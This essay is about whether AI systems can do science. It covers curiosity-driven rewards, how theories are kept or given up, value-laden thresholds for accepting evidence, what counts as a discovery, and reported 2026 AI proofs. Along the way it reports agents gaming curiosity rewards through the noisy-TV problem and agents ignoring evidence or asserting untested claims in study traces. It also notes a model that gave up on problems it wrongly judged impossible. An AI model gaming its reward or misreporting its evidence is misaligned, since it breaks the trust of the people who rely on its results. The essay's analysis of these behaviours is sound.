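*AI Can’t Do Science…And Neither Can Other Humans*, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, replies to the claim that AI can't do science even in principle because it doesn't come up with its own problems. A physicist might talk about the great unsolved problems at dinner every night until her child grows up to work on them. The child's goals came from a parent, but we would still call the child a scientist. Similarly, in publicly funded research, voters elect representatives, who fund agencies, which give money to scientists whose problems they like. If scientists had to come up with their problems independently, these researchers would only be the public's instruments. 4gravitons takes this reasoning to the absurd conclusion that only the curious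 taxpayer is a real scientist.

Popa could answer that the physicist's child might have become a dentist. An employed chemist can likewise resign, or tell her manager that the question is a waste of time, whereas the laboratory agent presumably continues until someone stops it. This freedom to drop a goal is a real difference, but it is a separate matter from where the goal came from, and it doesn't obviously make anyone better at reaching the goal.

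It helps if the agent can recognize a badly put question. Suppose it discovers that the wells contain no lead and that the lead in the samples came from brass fittings on the sampling pump. A good researcher would then investigate the pump instead of the valley. In Popa's terms, this is still a sub-goal because people ultimately want safe water, but sub-goals can include a great deal of science. An AI system told only to do good physics, as 4gravitons imagines, might come up with hypotheses that the person who instructed it had never thought of.

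### Choosing what to study

In *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, Khosrowi distinguishes carrying out research from setting its agenda, which means judging which questions, hypotheses and experiments are worth pursuing. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold carried out research when it predicted the shapes of proteins. People had already decided that these shapes were worth knowing and what would count as finding one. According to Khosrowi, AI often does well at carrying out research when the problem has clear limits, good data exist, and there are too many possibilities for people to search.

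AI systems have begun to help set research agendas. Khosrowi describes SciMuse, a system that suggested research ideas to 110 research group leaders in the Max Planck Society. They rated how interesting 4,400 of its ideas were, and gave almost a quarter of them 4 or 5 out of 5. Google's "AI co-scientist" proposed hypotheses about how genes move between bacteria, and the one it ranked highest matched a hypothesis that a group at Imperial College London had confirmed but not yet published. That group had chosen the question, however, so the system set only part of the agenda.

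Khosrowi worries about the standards behind such recommendations. Some systems learn from published papers to predict what scientists will study next. But the published record contains only research that was funded, finished and published, so an idea may be neglected for bad reasons. Researchers can also make a prediction come true by taking it as advice. Khosrowi mentions one system, by Jamshid Sourati and James Evans, that is designed to avoid this. It uses data on who has worked with whom to find promising hypotheses that researchers are unlikely to reach on their own.

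In the valley, a system trained on the published record might suggest the mine, because mines are a popular subject. The neglected question may be whether the new water supply is more acidic than the old one and is dissolving the pipes. To raise that question, the system needs to judge what is worth asking by some standard other than what chemists usually ask. It doesn't obviously need to invent that standard, since human students also learn from their teachers what is interesting, and most never improve on what they were taught.

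### Taking an active part

A system that sets no agenda may still do more than a thermometer. *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency* (Van Lier, 2023) starts from the philosopher Claus Beisbart's definition of experimenting, which requires a person to intervene on something and observe it, both with the overall aim of learning how it behaves. Van Lier says a technology plays an active role if it can intervene and observe *by itself*. A centrifuge plays a passive role, because a scientist uses it to intervene.

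Van Lier's main example comes from quantum computing, where slight disturbances can destroy the states that store information. Researchers have designed AI systems that would detect and correct these errors while the computer is running, though when she wrote, they had tested the systems only in simulation. The laboratory agent also meets both conditions.

Van Lier deliberately does not require a system to aim at learning something, because she thinks it can play an active role even if people use it as an instrument. This is a sensible way to describe a division of labour, but it leaves out the condition that Popa's argument is about.

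In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) argue that an agent is something that things can be "up to". It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. The cat's behaviour also depends on what that cat has learned. A self-driving laboratory, in which an AI system forms hypotheses and a robot tests them, can run for a long time without help, but they hold that people still prescribe what it does and how. They concluded that the language models of the time were not yet agents, and suggested that combining memory and laboratory tools might produce one.

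Their standard doesn't require life or consciousness, so a better-engineered AI system might meet it. Suppose the agent works in the valley for six months and learns from its own mistakes that well 9 gives misleading readings after rain. If it then changes its sampling plan, that decision comes from its own history, much as the cat's does, although the laboratory still chose the valley.

### Rewarding curiosity

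A curious system might be able to find its own questions. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) ask whether the motives of good scientists, including curiosity, surprise and interest, can be turned into quantities that a machine can compute and maximise.

AI researchers already have a simple version of curiosity. In a game such as Super Mario, a player has to make many moves before finishing a level, so a program that earns a reward only at the end gets almost no guidance along the way. Researchers therefore also reward the program for getting into situations that it predicts badly. In the simplest version, the reward is the error in predicting the next observation:

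reward = (what the agent observes − what it predicted)²

Suppose an agent finds a switch and doesn't know whether it controls a lamp. We write 1 if the lamp lights and 0 if it doesn't, and the agent predicts 0.5. The lamp lights, so the reward is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. After a few more tries the agent predicts 1, the reward falls to 0, and the agent looks for something else. Krenn and Champion report that agents with this kind of reward can play many computer games without using the score.

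But suppose the agent also finds a machine that tosses a fair coin, and we write 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The best possible prediction is always 0.5, so the error never falls below 0.25. Once the agent has learned how everything else works, the coin gives it more reward than anything else. AI researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and let their agents switch it to a random channel, and the agents learned to reach the goal much more slowly. In the valley, such an agent might ignore the mine and spend the summer watching a broken sensor that gives random readings.

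Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed one remedy in 1991, which was to reward the agent for *improving* its predictions. Learning about the lamp reduces the error from 0.25 to 0, but watching the coin doesn't reduce the error at all. Krenn and Champion similarly distinguish Shannon's surprisal, which measures how unlikely an observation was, from Bayesian surprise, which measures how much the observation changes one's beliefs. Each toss of a coin we know is fair has a surprisal of 1 bit but a Bayesian surprise of zero, because it doesn't change our beliefs about the coin.

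An agent that sought Bayesian surprise would ignore the coin, but it might still memorise the position of every pebble in the stream, which would be new to it and learnable but which nobody needs to know. So Krenn and Champion treat interest as a further problem. Psychologists often say that people find something interesting when it is new and complex but they feel able to understand it. Krenn helped build SciMuse, but even with more than 4,000 rated ideas, he and Champion can't yet explain what makes an idea interesting.

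Some researchers take encouragement from Chef Watson, an IBM program from 2013 that invented recipes. It measured novelty by Bayesian surprise and estimated how pleasant a dish would be from data on flavours and people's ratings of them. Chefs judged many of the recipes both new and good. The method worked because IBM had data on what people like to eat. Nobody has comparable data for predicting which discoveries will matter, since some take decades to prove important.

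Krenn and Champion also wonder whether the knowledge that they will die drives some scientists, and whether a finite life would motivate machines too. They leave open whether feelings such as wonder require a living body. For laboratory work, a computed reward would probably be enough if it led the agent to the right questions.

People don't choose to be born curious, but the goals they pursue out of curiosity are still their own. This suggests that a curious machine could have its own goals too, though Popa could say it would be pursuing a human goal because an engineer chose to reward prediction errors.

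### Results that a theory forbids

A curious agent may still accept bad answers. John Haugeland, who complained that computers don't give a damn, explained what he thought it took to get answers right in "Truth and Rule-Following", an essay in his 1998 book *Having Thought*. He began from the fact that a whole community can be wrong about some things, such as whether its water contains lead. It can't be wrong in this way about whether a bow is a polite greeting, because a bow is one if everybody treats it as one. Temple explains in *Answering Dreyfus's Challenge* (2017) that Haugeland concluded there must be two standards for a claim: whether people followed their community's accepted procedures in making it, and whether it is true of the thing itself.

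Jackman's *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* illustrates Haugeland's account of how we can discover that we were wrong about a thing when all we ever have is more observations. In his example, an animal looks like a deer from far away and like a cow from nearby. These observations conflict only because we hold that deer don't turn into cows. Given that rule, several close looks at a cow can overturn one distant glimpse of a deer. We therefore need to be able to recognise animals and also to notice when a combination of results breaks the rules. A chess player similarly has to recognise a rook and notice when someone has moved it diagonally.

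A scientific theory supplies such rules. Haugeland said that it must have an "excluded zone" of results that we could recognise if we got them but that are impossible under the theory. No result could count against a theory that excluded nothing. For example, water is electrically neutral, so the positive and negative charges of the ions dissolved in it have to balance. Suppose the agent measures the ions in well 4 and finds 4 units of positive charge but only 2.5 of negative charge. Each measurement looks fine by itself, but at least one is wrong or the agent has missed some ions.

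In *Beholdenness to entities and the concept of ‘Dasein’*, McManus describes Haugeland's view that an honest scientist then refuses to accept the impossible result, suspects her own procedure, and checks it repeatedly. If she finds nothing wrong with it, she has to begin doubting the theory. In the case of well 4, a chemist would look for an ion that the agent hadn't tested for, such as bicarbonate, long before she questioned whether charges balance.

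A surprising scientific result may come from a mistake. In 2011, a team of physicists timed neutrinos, which are nearly massless particles, over the roughly 730 km from Geneva to central Italy. The neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. The team looked for a mistake for months, and most physicists assumed there was one. Early in 2012, the team found a badly connected optical cable. A surprising result can also survive checking and lead to a new theory, as happened with Mercury. Its orbit shifted slightly more each century than Newton's theory allowed. Astronomers checked the figures and searched for an unseen planet that might be pulling on it, but the anomaly remained, and in 1915 Einstein explained it with a new theory of gravity.

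In a 2006 discussion with Pagondiotis, Haugeland said that science requires two kinds of responsibility. Most research needs only the ordinary kind, a determination to make theory and observation agree. A scientist needs the other kind when years of effort fail and she has to face the possibility of giving up the theory on which her whole working life depends.

### A committed person or a good procedure?

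A procedure can do much of this. Suppose a physicist thought, before the neutrino experiment, that neutrinos had a one in a million chance of being able to travel faster than light, and that there was a one in a hundred chance that a hidden fault would make them appear to. After the result, a fault is 10,000 times as likely as new physics, so she rejects the result and checks her cables. Now suppose another team gets the same figure with completely separate equipment, and that an unrelated fault would produce that figure only one time in a hundred. A fault is now only 100 times as likely as new physics. After a second repetition the two explanations are equally likely, and after a third, new physics is 100 times as likely as a fault.

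By this calculation, she should at first refuse to accept the result, then recheck it, and eventually give up the theory. A program could do the same calculation and wouldn't need courage to act on it. A program may still ignore its evidence, as Ríos-García and colleagues found, but that is a failure to follow the procedure, and better training might correct it.

A follower of Haugeland could object that the calculation assumes too much. Scientists rely on theories to build their instruments and interpret the readings, so if they abandon a theory, they may also lose the evidence against it. Haugeland drew this conclusion himself, and compared such a collapse to a death. The calculation also compares only explanations that someone has already thought of, so nobody in 1880 could have calculated the probability of Einstein's theory.

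Commitment doesn't remove this serious limit on the procedure. An astronomer in 1880 could have been fully prepared to give up Newton's theory and still have had no theory to replace it. McManus raises a similar difficulty for Haugeland, whose account doesn't explain how results that persistently conflict with a failed theory could guide anyone to a better one.

Jackman has a different objection. On Haugeland's view, the basic rules of a theory can't turn out to be false, only unworkable, in which case we stop using them. If we discovered that all the animals we call cats had always been robots, Haugeland would have to say that there had never been any cats. It seems more natural to say that there were cats and we were wrong about them. If Jackman is right, giving up a theory is more like correcting an ordinary mistake than like dying, which makes it easier to believe that a machine could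 do it.

Haugeland himself denied that machines could take responsibility because people can refuse to follow the rules they are given, whereas a computer can't refuse to run its highest-priority program. Suppose the company that owns the mine also owns the agent, and orders it to leave the wells downstream out of its report. A committed chemist might refuse, but developers already train language models to refuse some of their users' instructions, and they could train one to refuse this order too. Haugeland would say that the model was just obeying its training. He would have a point about the model's character, but the villagers would still get the full report.

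It is also hard to say what the commitment consists of. The philosopher Steven Crowell quotes Haugeland's description of it as a "resilient and resolute first-person stance" whose authority comes only from itself. Crowell finds something paradoxical in this, because if nothing binds me except my own resolve, I seem free to release myself whenever the results become inconvenient.

Caring about a theory can even hinder scientific work. Joseph Priestley isolated oxygen in 1774, but he explained it in terms of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. Priestley was a great scientist, yet he defended the phlogiston theory until he died in 1804, after other chemists had used oxygen to overthrow it. Haugeland allowed for such cases, because he claimed only that *some* people must *sometimes* take the deeper kind of responsibility. On that view, a research community could include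 a laboratory agent that lacked this responsibility, as long as some of the chemists around it were willing to change their minds. His argument is a stronger objection to science done entirely without people.

### Does science need human lives?

Buccella (2026) argues in *Should We Expect AI to ‘Do’ Science?* that a science without people would be a caricature, partly because AI depends on what people have already found out. AlphaFold, for example, could predict protein structures only because scientists had already worked out many others. But a chemistry student also depends on two centuries of other people's work. Buccella adds that AI models don't learn directly from the world, because people have to tell them what it is like. This fits AlphaFold better than it fits an agent that adds chloride to a vial and watches what happens.

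Buccella also argues that scientists create knowledge through skilled practice and debate, rather than simply recording facts. They use agreed standards that, in her view, reflect social and political values. She concludes that science can be an authority on nature only because it grows out of shared human goals and experiences.

This doesn't follow if "authority" means being right. Whether a measurement of lead is correct doesn't depend on who makes it, and an agent with no life outside the laboratory could make a correct one. But people also treat scientific results as settled and act on them, for example by closing a well. Somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough for that, because the chemistry of lead doesn't determine it. On this point, Buccella's argument overlaps with an older one.

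### How sure is sure enough?

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgments *as scientists*. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner said we should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

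Suppose the agent is considering the hypothesis that a well is free of lead, which has probability p. If the agent accepts the hypothesis and it is false, people drink lead, a loss of C1. If the agent rejects the hypothesis and it is true, the village closes a good well, a loss of C2. Correct decisions carry no loss.

Accepting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. Rejecting is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C2. Accepting is the better choice when

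(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2

Adding p × C1 to both sides gives C1 < p × (C1 + C2), and so the rule is to accept when

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

Suppose p is 0.95 and C2 is 2. If people drink from the well, C1 might be 100. The threshold is then 100/102, or about 0.98, so the laboratory should not accept that the well is free of lead. If a builder uses the water only to mix concrete, C1 might be 10. The threshold is then 10/12, or about 0.83, so the laboratory should accept the claim on the same evidence.

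Only the relative severity of the two kinds of mistake matters. A laboratory that always requires 95% certainty treats one kind as 19 times as bad as the other, whether or not anyone there has thought about it.

The agent can use the same reasoning to decide when to test again. Suppose a further test would settle the question for certain, at a cost of 1. For drinking water, accepting without the test has an expected cost of 0.05 × 100 = 5, and rejecting without it has an expected cost of 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. Both are more than 1, so the test is worth paying for. For the builder's water, accepting without the test has an expected cost of only 0.5, so the test would waste money. An agent that followed this rule would check more carefully when more was at stake, as we would expect of a chemist who cared about the village. But the agent can follow the rule by calculation alone, without caring what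 happens to anybody.

### Who sets the costs?

The rule doesn't supply C1 and C2. The laboratory could ask the villagers or the council that would have to pay for a new well, and their answers might be very different. A mining company that feared a lawsuit might prefer a low value for C1. The agent could suggest figures, but Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued some people's lives above others', which is a reason not to let the agent do this unsupervised.

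In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey suggested keeping such judgments out of science. Scientists would report only how probable a hypothesis is, and others would decide what to do. The laboratory agent would report a probability of 0.95, and the council would apply the rule. This arrangement would suit many purposes, but Rudner had already pointed out that a scientist who reports 0.95 has accepted that figure and could be wrong about it too.

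Heather Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument in 2000, showed how early these decisions begin. One of her examples was research on rats that had eaten dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver on three occasions and disagreed about how many rats had tumours. Someone had to decide how to count the borderline slides. Counting them all as tumours risks unnecessary regulation, and counting none of them risks people's health.

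The laboratory agent constantly faces decisions like this, such as whether a faint cloudiness counts as a solid or whether to throw out a reading from a dirty vial. Each decision affects p before the council sees it. Nobody can give the agent a separate pair of costs for each one, so it needs to be able to apply a general instruction, such as to protect the people who drink the water, to cases that nobody listed. As with swapped vials and dirty pipettes, this seems to take persistence rather than feeling.

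Stronger feelings might make an agent worse at pursuing a scientific goal. Douglas accepts letting values decide how much evidence is enough, but not letting them take the place of evidence. A chemist who desperately wants a village to keep its well may mistake a faintly cloudy vial of water for a clear one.

Sometimes the council's values for C1 and C2 are wrong. Suppose the agent reads in the district's health records that the last time the village lost a well, people drank from the river and several caught cholera. Closing a safe well is then far worse than the council assumed. If C2 is 50, the threshold falls to 0.67 even with C1 still at 100, so at a probability of 0.95 the well should stay open. A system that only applied the council's figures would recommend closing it, but a better one would report what it had found about the river and ask the council to reconsider, since the villagers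 are the ones who would have to drink the water.

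## Can AI make discoveries without caring or self-knowledge?

Suppose the laboratory agent works out that the lead in the valley's samples came from the pump's brass fittings. Nobody knew this before, but some philosophers would deny that the agent had discovered it. In *Can AI Make Scientific Discoveries?*, Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini (2025) argues that a discovery is an achievement that requires a level of competence and self-knowledge AI doesn't yet have.

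### Finding and discovering

A Roman child once fell through a hole on the site of the emperor Nero's buried palace. He found something important, but we wouldn't credit him with an archaeological discovery. Bergamaschi Ganapini discusses this case and proposes two principles that exclude it from counting as a discovery. Duede and Friedman (2025) quote and reject both principles in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*.

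Her competence principle is that a finding counts as a discovery only if it expresses the finder's competence in the field, or is at least linked to it. The finder can show this by reasoning in ways that suit the field, or by explaining afterwards why the finding matters. Her meta-reflection principle is that the finder also needs some insight into that competence. Both principles resemble Sosa's account of the archer who hits the target through skill and the hunter who also judges well whether to shoot.

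The palaeontologists who found *Tiktaalik* satisfy both principles. In 2004, after years of searching in the Canadian Arctic, Neil Shubin, Edward Daeschler and Farish Jenkins dug up a fossil with the scales and fins of a fish but the mobile neck and strong ribs that suit an animal in transition from water to land. They knew enough geology and anatomy to predict where they might find such an animal and what it would look like. They also knew what their methods could and couldn't show.

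AI systems seem to do worse because nobody can see how they reach their answers. As Duede and Friedman reconstruct the argument, we can't tell whether a model relied on relevant features or accidental ones, or whether any reasons it gives are really its reasons. A model can attach a probability to each answer, but that doesn't show that it knows how confident it should be.

This is less of an obstacle than it looks, because a laboratory can test an agent without looking inside it. Shuffling the vials was enough to show that Tracker went by chemistry and Rote by the order of the rack. Self-knowledge can be tested from the outside too. If an agent says it is 90% sure of each of 200 answers, about 180 should be right. Duede and Friedman add that scientists often don't know how they reached their own discoveries. August Kekulé, for example, supposedly found the structure of benzene in a dream.

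### Did Bell Burnell lack competence?

In 1974, Chinese farmers digging a well near Xi'an hit pieces of pottery shaped like parts of human bodies. Archaeologists worked out that these belonged to the Terracotta Army, which guards the tomb of China's first emperor. Duede and Friedman agree with Bergamaschi Ganapini that people like these farmers don't make a scientific discovery, but they think her principles give the wrong answer about the first pulsar.

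In late 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, a second-year doctoral student, was monitoring the charts from a new radio telescope. She noticed "scruff" that came from a single patch of sky and recurred at regular intervals. She couldn't explain it or say whether it mattered, but she kept investigating and took it to her supervisor, Antony Hewish. He and others worked out that it came from a new kind of object, now called a pulsar. Hewish later shared a Nobel Prize but Bell Burnell didn't, and the resulting controversy suggests that people think the discovery was hers. Duede and Friedman conclude that a discoverer doesn't need to be competent in the field.

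The case supports only the narrower conclusion that people can make discoveries they can't explain. Bell Burnell lacked the expertise to explain the signal, but she could read the charts. She had helped to build the telescope and had learned to tell radio sources from interference, which an untrained visitor could not do. Her finding expressed this competence, which was more modest than the ability to explain pulsars. Bergamaschi Ganapini can therefore keep her principle if it requires only competence of this kind. But the principle then gives no general reason to exclude AI, since a program that reliably picked out signals unlike any it had recorded before would have a similar competence.

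Duede and Friedman also suggest that the only reflective insight available to Bell Burnell was that she didn't know what to think. That insight was still useful, since a more confident student might have dismissed the scruff as interference or rashly announced that she had heard from aliens. Duede and Friedman reply that a suitably programmed AI might, like her, collect more data without being able to reflect. If they are right, a discoverer needs some way to register uncertainty, but no richer self-knowledge.

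Caring plays a larger role in their account of the case than they acknowledge. They write that Bell Burnell continued because she was "inquisitive and motivated". A student who found the charts tedious might have seen the same scruff and ignored it.

Her motivation made her spend more time on a faint signal that could easily have been nothing. Telescope time is too limited for software to recheck every odd signal, and many are interference, so the software would have to judge which ones deserved another look. Krenn and Champion couldn't yet explain what makes something interesting. Still, this calls for ranking the signals well and persisting with the best of them, which gives us no reason to think that an observer who felt nothing about the stars would have missed the pulsar.

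### Gaps in knowledge

Duede and Friedman propose that to discover something is to reveal or bridge a gap in knowledge. Bell Burnell revealed a gap when she found a signal that existing knowledge couldn't explain. The palaeontologists bridged a gap they already knew about when they found an animal between fish and four-legged land animals.

Their main example of an AI discovery concerns *online bin packing*. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and you have to put each one in a box before seeing the next, using as few boxes as possible. A common rule, called best-fit, puts each item where it will leave the least room. Suppose no item is smaller than 2 units, two open boxes have 4 and 6 units of room, and an item of size 3 arrives. Best-fit puts the item in the first box and leaves 1 unit, which no item can fill. Putting it in the second box would leave 4 and 3 units, both usable.

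Researchers at Google DeepMind had a language model write short programs for choosing which box to put each item in. A separate program used each of them to pack a series of items and counted the boxes. The system saved the programs that worked, gave the model some of the best to improve on, and repeated this about a million times. It produced a new program that packs items tightly, but not so tightly that it leaves useless gaps.

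Duede and Friedman say the system discovered this rule without any insight into its own competence or any general understanding of mathematics. It also didn't care about boxes in any demanding sense. It ranked rules by a count and kept running because its programmers had put the process in a loop.

The farmers pose some difficulty for their proposal, because they also uncovered something historians hadn't known about. Duede and Friedman answer that the farmers didn't *succeed* in revealing a gap, because they exposed the statues by accident. But to tell a success from an accident, we need to know what the finder was trying to do or was good at, so an aim or a competence is necessary after all. The bin-packing system can meet that condition, since it was searching for rules that used fewer boxes.

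They also appeal to how people talk. They imagine a future version of AlphaFold that predicts a protein's shape, which an automated process then uses to design a cure for baldness. It would be strange, they argue, to say that the shape had led to a cure but was still undiscovered. That would be strange, but it shows only that *somebody or something* had discovered the shape, and the discoverer could be AlphaFold's designers rather than AlphaFold.

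### Shares of a discovery

Duede and Friedman are open to another view, which Elinor Clark and Donal Khosrowi put forward in 2022. Clark and Khosrowi think it is usually a mistake to look for one discoverer. They imagine Eric, a research assistant who knows no biochemistry but, by following instructions, calculates the shapes of proteins faster and more accurately than anyone else on the team. It seems wrong to call Eric the discoverer, but also wrong to treat him as equipment.

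Clark and Khosrowi conclude that the team as a whole makes the discovery, and that its members deserve different shares of the credit. A member's share depends on how much difference their contribution made, how hard it would have been to replace, how much time and effort it took, how directly it bore on the result, how original it was, and how far they led the work or acted independently. Clark and Khosrowi don't treat any of these factors as necessary. They rate AlphaFold highly on most of them but not on leadership, because it didn't choose its own question.

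On this view, a system can take part in a discovery without understanding why it matters, as long as someone else in the group understands this. This doesn't refute Bergamaschi Ganapini, who denies only that current AI can make discoveries *independently*. But it makes the dispute easier to handle. Although experts might not agree on what counts as a scientific discovery by an AI, as RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) warned, they may find it easier to agree on who did which part of the work.

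### What people contributed in 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude. Alpöge cared about the problem and, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, told a television channel after graduating from Harvard that solving it was his dream.

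The work took about six weeks. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that Alpöge set the direction and Claude did much of the technical work. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, which used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge replaced this technique with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that Claude suggested the square root of X, a quantity in the argument.

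Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. He isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and he warned that his description of them "might make zero sense". A written version would have run to more than 250,000 pages, so he released about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The next day, the Lean community confirmed that all the files worked, that the proof was of the right statement, and that it rested on no unproven assumptions (Techno-Science, *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

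Luck can't explain 17 million correct lines, and nobody had the answer to give to Claude. So the proof expresses mathematical competence by the standard that separated Tracker from Rote. Some of that competence was Alpöge's and some was Claude's. Bergamaschi Ganapini's principles allow a group to make a discovery. Alpöge, at least, knew very well which parts he didn't understand, so he and Claude may satisfy the principles together.

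People contributed less to another result. In the 3-SAT problem, a computer has to determine whether any combination of n yes-or-no choices satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ steps. About 25 years ago, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, that the number of steps needed must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted it.

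The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log(n)). Because √log(n) grows without limit, the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, though very slowly. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's algorithm with no human input. People had posed the question and made the answer important by relying on the hypothesis in hundreds of studies, but nobody's concern for the answer guided the model while it found that core.

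In November, Anthropic named Claude as the author of a 70-page paper that proves Valiant's conjecture, which concerns the difficulty of a calculation called the permanent. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's statement that no human mathematician had checked the proof, although the proof-checking program Lean had.

### "Keep going"

In some other projects, people supplied something like motivation. Anthropic describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Most of his messages were variants of "keep going" or "believe in yourself". Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 more agents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. This produced a new lower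 bound, but not a proof of the hypothesis.

Anthropic's researchers also found weaknesses in cryptographic systems using a Claude model. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that people mostly managed the project, wrote simple prompts and verified the results. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces some of the prompts. One includes the complaint that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". Others include instructions not to change targets and to find something worth publishing.

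This suggests that self-knowledge affects performance. If the complaint was accurate, the model underestimated what it could do and might have given up if nobody had known it was capable of more. The prompts are weaker evidence that performance depends on caring, because a simple script could send "keep going" every hour. The script would need a signal to stop, but for a proof written in Lean, the proof checker could provide one.

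A system with nothing to lose may even have an advantage. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says that OpenAI's earlier proof of a related result uses many ideas that people had toyed with but may have lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. Trying takes courage because a young mathematician who spends three years on an idea that fails may not get another job. Claude faced no such risk when it failed 650 times.

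Impagliazzo told the news agency AFP that he would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain their thinking, which he considers often more valuable than the solution (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026). Duede and Friedman also accept that explanations help scientists decide which results deserve more work. But someone other than the discoverer can provide the explanation. Mathematicians are already trying to extract shorter arguments from the Riemann proof, much as Hewish and others explained Bell Burnell's signal.

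### How agents handle evidence

In *AI cannot automate science*, Buccella (January 2026) wrote that AI was still far from automating science and might never do so. One of her reasons was that systems without common sense may recommend unrealistic or irrelevant experiments. The mathematical results don't bear on this objection, because mathematicians rarely need experiments. More relevant evidence comes from Ríos-García and colleagues' April 2026 study of more than 25,000 runs by AI agents in eight scientific domains.

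In some domains, such as simulating molecules, the agents had to carry out a known procedure. In others, such as identifying ions or working out a hidden electrical circuit, they had to form hypotheses and test them. Ríos-García and colleagues ran each of three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b) with two kinds of control software.

Each run leaves a trace, a record of what the agent wrote, did and observed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled every step as forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence, testing a prediction, justifying a conclusion, updating a belief or committing to a hypothesis. It then linked the steps that depended on one another, and the researchers counted how often certain patterns appeared. The vials in this table are invented, but the percentages come from the study.

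| What the agent does | How it might look with a vial | Share of traces |
|---|---|---|
| Never updates a belief | Suspects lead at the start and still does at the end | 71% |
| Ignores evidence | Sees the solid dissolve in ammonia and carries on as if it hadn't | 68% |
| Makes a claim without testing it | Writes "probably lead" and never tests for lead | 53% |
| Revises a belief after contrary evidence | Suspects lead, sees the solid dissolve in ammonia and switches to silver | 26% |
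| Tests one hypothesis in several independent ways | Checks for lead with chloride, iodide and sulphate | 7% |

These figures look terrible, but some are hard to interpret. The 71% of traces with no change of mind must include some in which nothing went wrong, because an agent whose first guess is right has no reason to change its mind. The agent changed its mind in the other 29%, and in 26% of all traces it did so because of contrary evidence. So when these agents revised a belief, they usually had a good reason.

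The agents also ignored evidence most often on the tasks they did best. The rate was 82% for tasks with a known procedure, which they often completed reliably, and 60% for tasks that required hypotheses, where they did much worse. Ignoring evidence therefore can't by itself explain why the agents failed. The rate may be higher for known procedures because they produce many results that need no response.

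There is also reason to be cautious about the labels, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was itself one of the three models tested. The 7% figure for independent tests is harder to dismiss, because a chemist who found lead in a village's water would normally want a second kind of test before closing the well.

Developers have since released more capable models than these three. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other two from 2025. In July 2026, Alpöge used the newer Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, another old problem. The newer models in *ChemDeduce* still often misidentified chemicals, but their accuracy doesn't show whether they ignore evidence. The figures from Ríos-García and colleagues are best read as describing agents from 2024 and 2025.

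### When nothing says the answer is wrong

Mathematical agents have a great advantage over the laboratory agent because they can check their proofs in Lean. The bin-packing system also had a program that scored each attempt. In the study by Ríos-García and colleagues, the researchers knew the right answers, but the agents had to decide for themselves when they had enough evidence.

Consider an agent that solves a problem half the time, with each attempt independent of the others. If a perfect checker examines every attempt, five attempts give about a 97% chance of finding a correct answer. Without a checker, the laboratory has five answers and doesn't know which are right. Choosing the most common answer won't help if the agent tends to make the same mistake. The chance that all five are right is only about 3%. In tests by Ríos-García and colleagues, the chance that agents succeeded on every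 attempt similarly fell below 5% after four to six attempts at identifying ions and working out molecular structures.

So an agent with mediocre reliability can make excellent discoveries if something else catches its mistakes. This also answers the researchers' argument that the way these agents reason can't justify their conclusions. In mathematics the justification comes from the check, so the Riemann proof is equally sound however Claude found it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program applies the basic rules of logic to each step, and that programmers have written several versions of it, so that a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

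Lean can confirm that an argument proves a formal statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement is the one mathematicians care about. People had to check this for the Riemann hypothesis. CzechCrunch reports that some of OpenAI's Lean proofs had similar faults in what they stated or assumed.

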